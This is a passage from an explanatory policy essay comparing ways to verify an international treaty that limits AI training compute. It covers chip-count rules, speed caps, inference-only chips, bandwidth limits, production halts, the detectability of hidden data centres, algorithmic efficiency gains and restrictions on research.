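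The 16-chip rule needs no new hardware. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect few private individuals, but it would affect universities and small companies. Under the draft, they would have to move clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips into larger monitored buildings and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inside those buildings, inspectors would still depend on immature methods for checking what the chips are doing.

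### Caps on a system's speed

Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would limit how fast a computing system may run. Miotti and colleagues would ban systems that can perform more than 10^19 operations a second, and Aguirre would ban those above 10^20. An H100 chip's top speed is about 10^15, so the bans would begin at roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Each proposal would also require a licence for systems a hundred times slower than its limit.

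The largest system that Miotti and colleagues allow would take about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, the training limit in both proposals, whereas the largest that Aguirre allows would take nine and a half months. The lower cap would therefore give other governments far more time to respond if a country expelled its inspectors.

A speed cap meets the first condition more fully than the 16-chip rule does, because a system above the cap would be illegal even in a monitored building. But an illegal system could be harder to recognise. Under the lower cap, a building with 50,000 H100s might contain one illegal system or five lawful ones, depending on how the operator has connected the chips. Inspectors could check the cabling with existing equipment, but they would have to return in case the operator changed it.

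The cap would mainly burden the largest AI companies. Scher and colleagues say that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are already operating, and the owners would have to divide or dismantle them. The cap would do little to meet the third and fourth conditions, because people could still hide smaller systems, and chip factories and data-centre builders would stay in business.

### Chips that cannot train

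Suppose most of the world's AI chips could run models but not train them. A treaty could then ban training-capable chips outside a few closely watched sites, and an inspector would only have to recognise the type of chip. That would restore the first two conditions across most of the industry. A factory that made the lawful chips might still be able to make the forbidden ones, as the Votkinsk plant could with missiles, so meeting the third condition would require inspectors at the factory.

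When Scher and Thiergart reviewed the idea in 2024, companies were designing chips to be especially good at inference, but generally not to be bad at training. Some inference chips lacked operations that training needs, but a capable government could probably send those operations to other chips or approximate them. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a purpose-built chip would take at least two years to develop and test, and longer to mass-produce. They also warned that making one secure against a government might prove "effectively impossible". The treaty would also have to deal with the millions of ordinary AI chips that companies already own.

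They were more hopeful about restricting the connections between chips. When many chips train a model together, they constantly exchange corrections to its parameters, whereas chips answering users' questions only have to take in and send out text. An operator could therefore divide a data centre into groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to everything else.

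Training Llama 3.1 405B in the usual way would require each group to send about 131 gigabytes a second, while answering questions with the same model would require about 85 kilobytes a second, 1.5 million times less. The communication-saving methods could reduce the training figure 10,000-fold, to 13 megabytes a second, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes a second, about a hundredth of that reduced figure.

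At this speed, loading the model would take 75 days. Operators would therefore need occasional periods with a fast connection, perhaps every 48 hours, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody used these periods for training. Companies might also have to stop generating images and video, which need more bandwidth than text. Scher and Thiergart expected engineers to have such a system ready in less than two years, mostly by adapting existing networking equipment.

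This restriction would make violations easier to recognise, because inspectors could look for a forbidden connection instead of a forbidden computation. But a group of 128 chips could still train a model by itself, reaching 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months, though 10^27 would take more than 600 years. The groups could also generate synthetic training data, since that is ordinary inference, and a few unrestricted chips elsewhere could train on it.

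Any of these hardware changes would raise costs for chipmakers and data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* does not estimate those costs but notes that extra chip area, electricity use and manufacturing complexity would affect whether the industry adopted such mechanisms.

### Halting chip production

Halting AI chip production would be closer to the INF Treaty, which banned making certain missiles as well as owning them. Scher and colleagues would stop production only at factories that inspectors could not monitor. They consider a complete halt as a fallback if monitoring failed, but would prefer that production continue for lawful uses.

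Governments would not need new technology to stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. They think nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex.

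Under a complete halt, any newly made AI chip would be illegal, which meets the first condition for new chips. Inspectors would still need production records or serial numbers to tell a new H100 from an old one. The third condition would hold only in part, because some of the same production lines also make smartphone chips. A factory could lawfully stay open to make those, and inspectors would have to check that it made no AI chips.

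A halt would do nothing about hidden chips at first, because the roughly 20 million chips that already exist would remain. Over time it would help with the fourth condition, because a cheater could not replace chips that failed. Scher and colleagues say that AI chips typically last only a few years, but owners who could not buy replacements would presumably use them for longer. Most of the burden would fall on lawful users, since hospitals and businesses would also have to rely on ageing chips.

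Destroying the existing chips and shutting down the supply chain would go further. A country that wanted to break the agreement would first have to rebuild the industry, which Scher and colleagues think might take a decade or more. They believe monitoring can work without this step, so they do not recommend it.

### How large a data centre could stay hidden

Even if seeing a banned cluster proves a violation, inspectors still have to find it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that they could find most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody had tried to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to find.

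The main sign of a large chip cluster is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and turns almost all of it into heat. It can fit into a building of 2,000 square metres, but it usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have cooling towers, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers beside a small building therefore looks unusual in a satellite photograph.

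A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

Electricity records would not reliably reveal a chip cluster. A steady load of 10 megawatts is noticeable, but it might belong to a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a chemical plant. A load of 0.1 megawatts would not stand out among the millions of medium-sized commercial customers in the United States. A government could also keep a cluster out of the records by generating its own power.

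Tracing chips through sales records works better than looking for buildings, but it leaves gaps. Epoch AI did not trace 4.5 million chips to an owning company. It attributed 3.36 million of these to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners, and the rest to China. Knowing a chip's owner does not reveal its location. A separate Epoch AI project, which looked only for large sites, identified the buildings that hold about 15% of the chips.

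Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public information and that concealment needs more study. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but Scher and Thiergart thought a government could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, which would use about as much power as 5,500 American homes. They therefore recommended tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding data centres.

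If inspectors tracked every new chip, a hidden stock could not grow, and inspectors would mainly have to search for chips made before the agreement. That search could still take years. Scher and colleagues plan to register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. They allow two years to find the clusters between 16 and 100. They also think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China despite American export controls.

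The draft agreement allows inspections of suspected sites, which the INF Treaty did not. The host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and officials could meanwhile watch the site and search vehicles that left. But every member of the agreement's council must consent to each inspection, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory. Whistleblowers might then matter more than inspectors, and the draft would require governments to offer them asylum.

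### When hidden chips are too few to matter

Whether hidden chips are too few to matter, as the fourth condition requires, depends heavily on the limit on training runs. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the same rate of 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per chip per day:

| Hidden H100s | Chance of finding the site | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
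| 100 | Very poor | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | Poor | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Good, unless somebody conceals it | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Good, but concealment is possible | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the fourth condition fails, because a site with 1,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in about a month and would be hard to distinguish from a hospital. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, that site would be too slow to be useful, and even a government with 10,000 hidden chips would have to keep them secret for eight years to complete a forbidden run. At the faster rate that Scher and colleagues assume, the run would take a little over three years.

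Hidden sites are another reason a higher limit is easier to police. But if models trained with 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP turned out to be dangerous, the agreement would fail even if inspectors could reliably verify a limit of 10^27.

Even the higher limit is less secure if a government hides several sites and connects them. Ten sites of 10,000 chips could together reach 10^27 FLOP in nine and a half months, if distance did not slow them down. But finding any one of them would prove a breach of the 16-chip rule. If inspectors had a 5% chance of finding each site within a year, as in the missile example, they would have a 40% chance of finding at least one.

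### Better training methods

All of these times assume that the computing needed to train a dangerous model stays the same from year to year, but better model designs and training data keep reducing it. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that it falls by a factor of three each year.

After three years at that rate, the computing needed would fall by a factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3). A model that once took 10^27 FLOP would take about 3.7 × 10^25, and the 10,000 hidden chips that needed eight years to train it could do so in three and a half months. To make the run take eight years again, inspectors would have to find any hidden site with more than about 370 chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis suggests they could not do.

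The yearly factor is uncertain, and small differences compound quickly. The table shows what other rates would mean for a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today:

| Yearly fall in computing needed | FLOP needed after three years | Time for 10,000 hidden chips | Hidden chips that would take eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^26 | 12 months | 1,250 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^25 | 3.5 months | 370 |
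| 5 times | 8 × 10^24 | 23 days | 80 |
| 10 times | 10^24 | 3 days | 10 |

Progress can also come in jumps. According to Ho and colleagues, the invention of the transformer, the design most language models use, cut the computing needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A jump like that would leave governments little time to tighten their limits.

More efficient chips would also make hidden sites harder to find. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the number of operations AI chips perform per unit of electricity grows about 1.6-fold each year, or about fourfold over three years. A site with the computing power of 370 H100s would then need only about 0.09 megawatts, so it could fit into a container like the one described above. The owner would first have to obtain new chips, which monitoring at the factories is meant to prevent.

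The 16-chip rule would become outdated just as fast. Today 16 H100s need about five years to train a model that takes 10^24 FLOP. If training efficiency tripled every year, after three years they could train an equally capable model in 67 days. To restore the five-year delay, the treaty would have to limit unmonitored owners to the equivalent of about 0.6 of an H100. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers could eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that monitoring them would be feasible or desirable.

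### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Governments would monitor some of this work and prohibit the rest, including teaching and publishing it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal unless it made AI more capable in general.

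Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. They would also compare the code for every approved training run with a list of permitted techniques. An unknown technique would be a sign of forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some basic technical knowledge.

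Governments and scientists have restricted knowledge before. Since 1946, American law has treated most information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment somebody creates it, even in a private laboratory. The courts have never settled whether this is compatible with free speech. In 1975, biologists voluntarily agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Neither case required governments to stop a large commercial industry from improving its main product.

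Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea but argue that a limit on computing alone would let AI advance through better methods. They also respond to the objection that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and data centres. A race to build superintelligence, they argue, would concentrate power far more, possibly in fewer than ten people. This reply is persuasive only to someone who shares their view of where the race leads, and a reader who expects slower or less dangerous progress could reasonably think the restrictions worse than the risk.

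A research ban would also be hard to verify. It meets none of the first three conditions, because lawful AI research would continue, a forbidden idea can look much like a permitted one, and universities would keep training people who could work on either. A method developed for medical images might also improve general-purpose models. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects, but they admit that a few people with ordinary computers might be enough to develop a different approach to AI.

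The ban might still be useful if it only slowed progress. A run that takes 10,000 hidden chips eight years today would take them three and a half months after three years of progress at a factor of three per year. If the ban cut that factor to 1.5, the run would still take more than two years. Koopmanschap and Barten leave it to future research to estimate how much a ban would slow progress.
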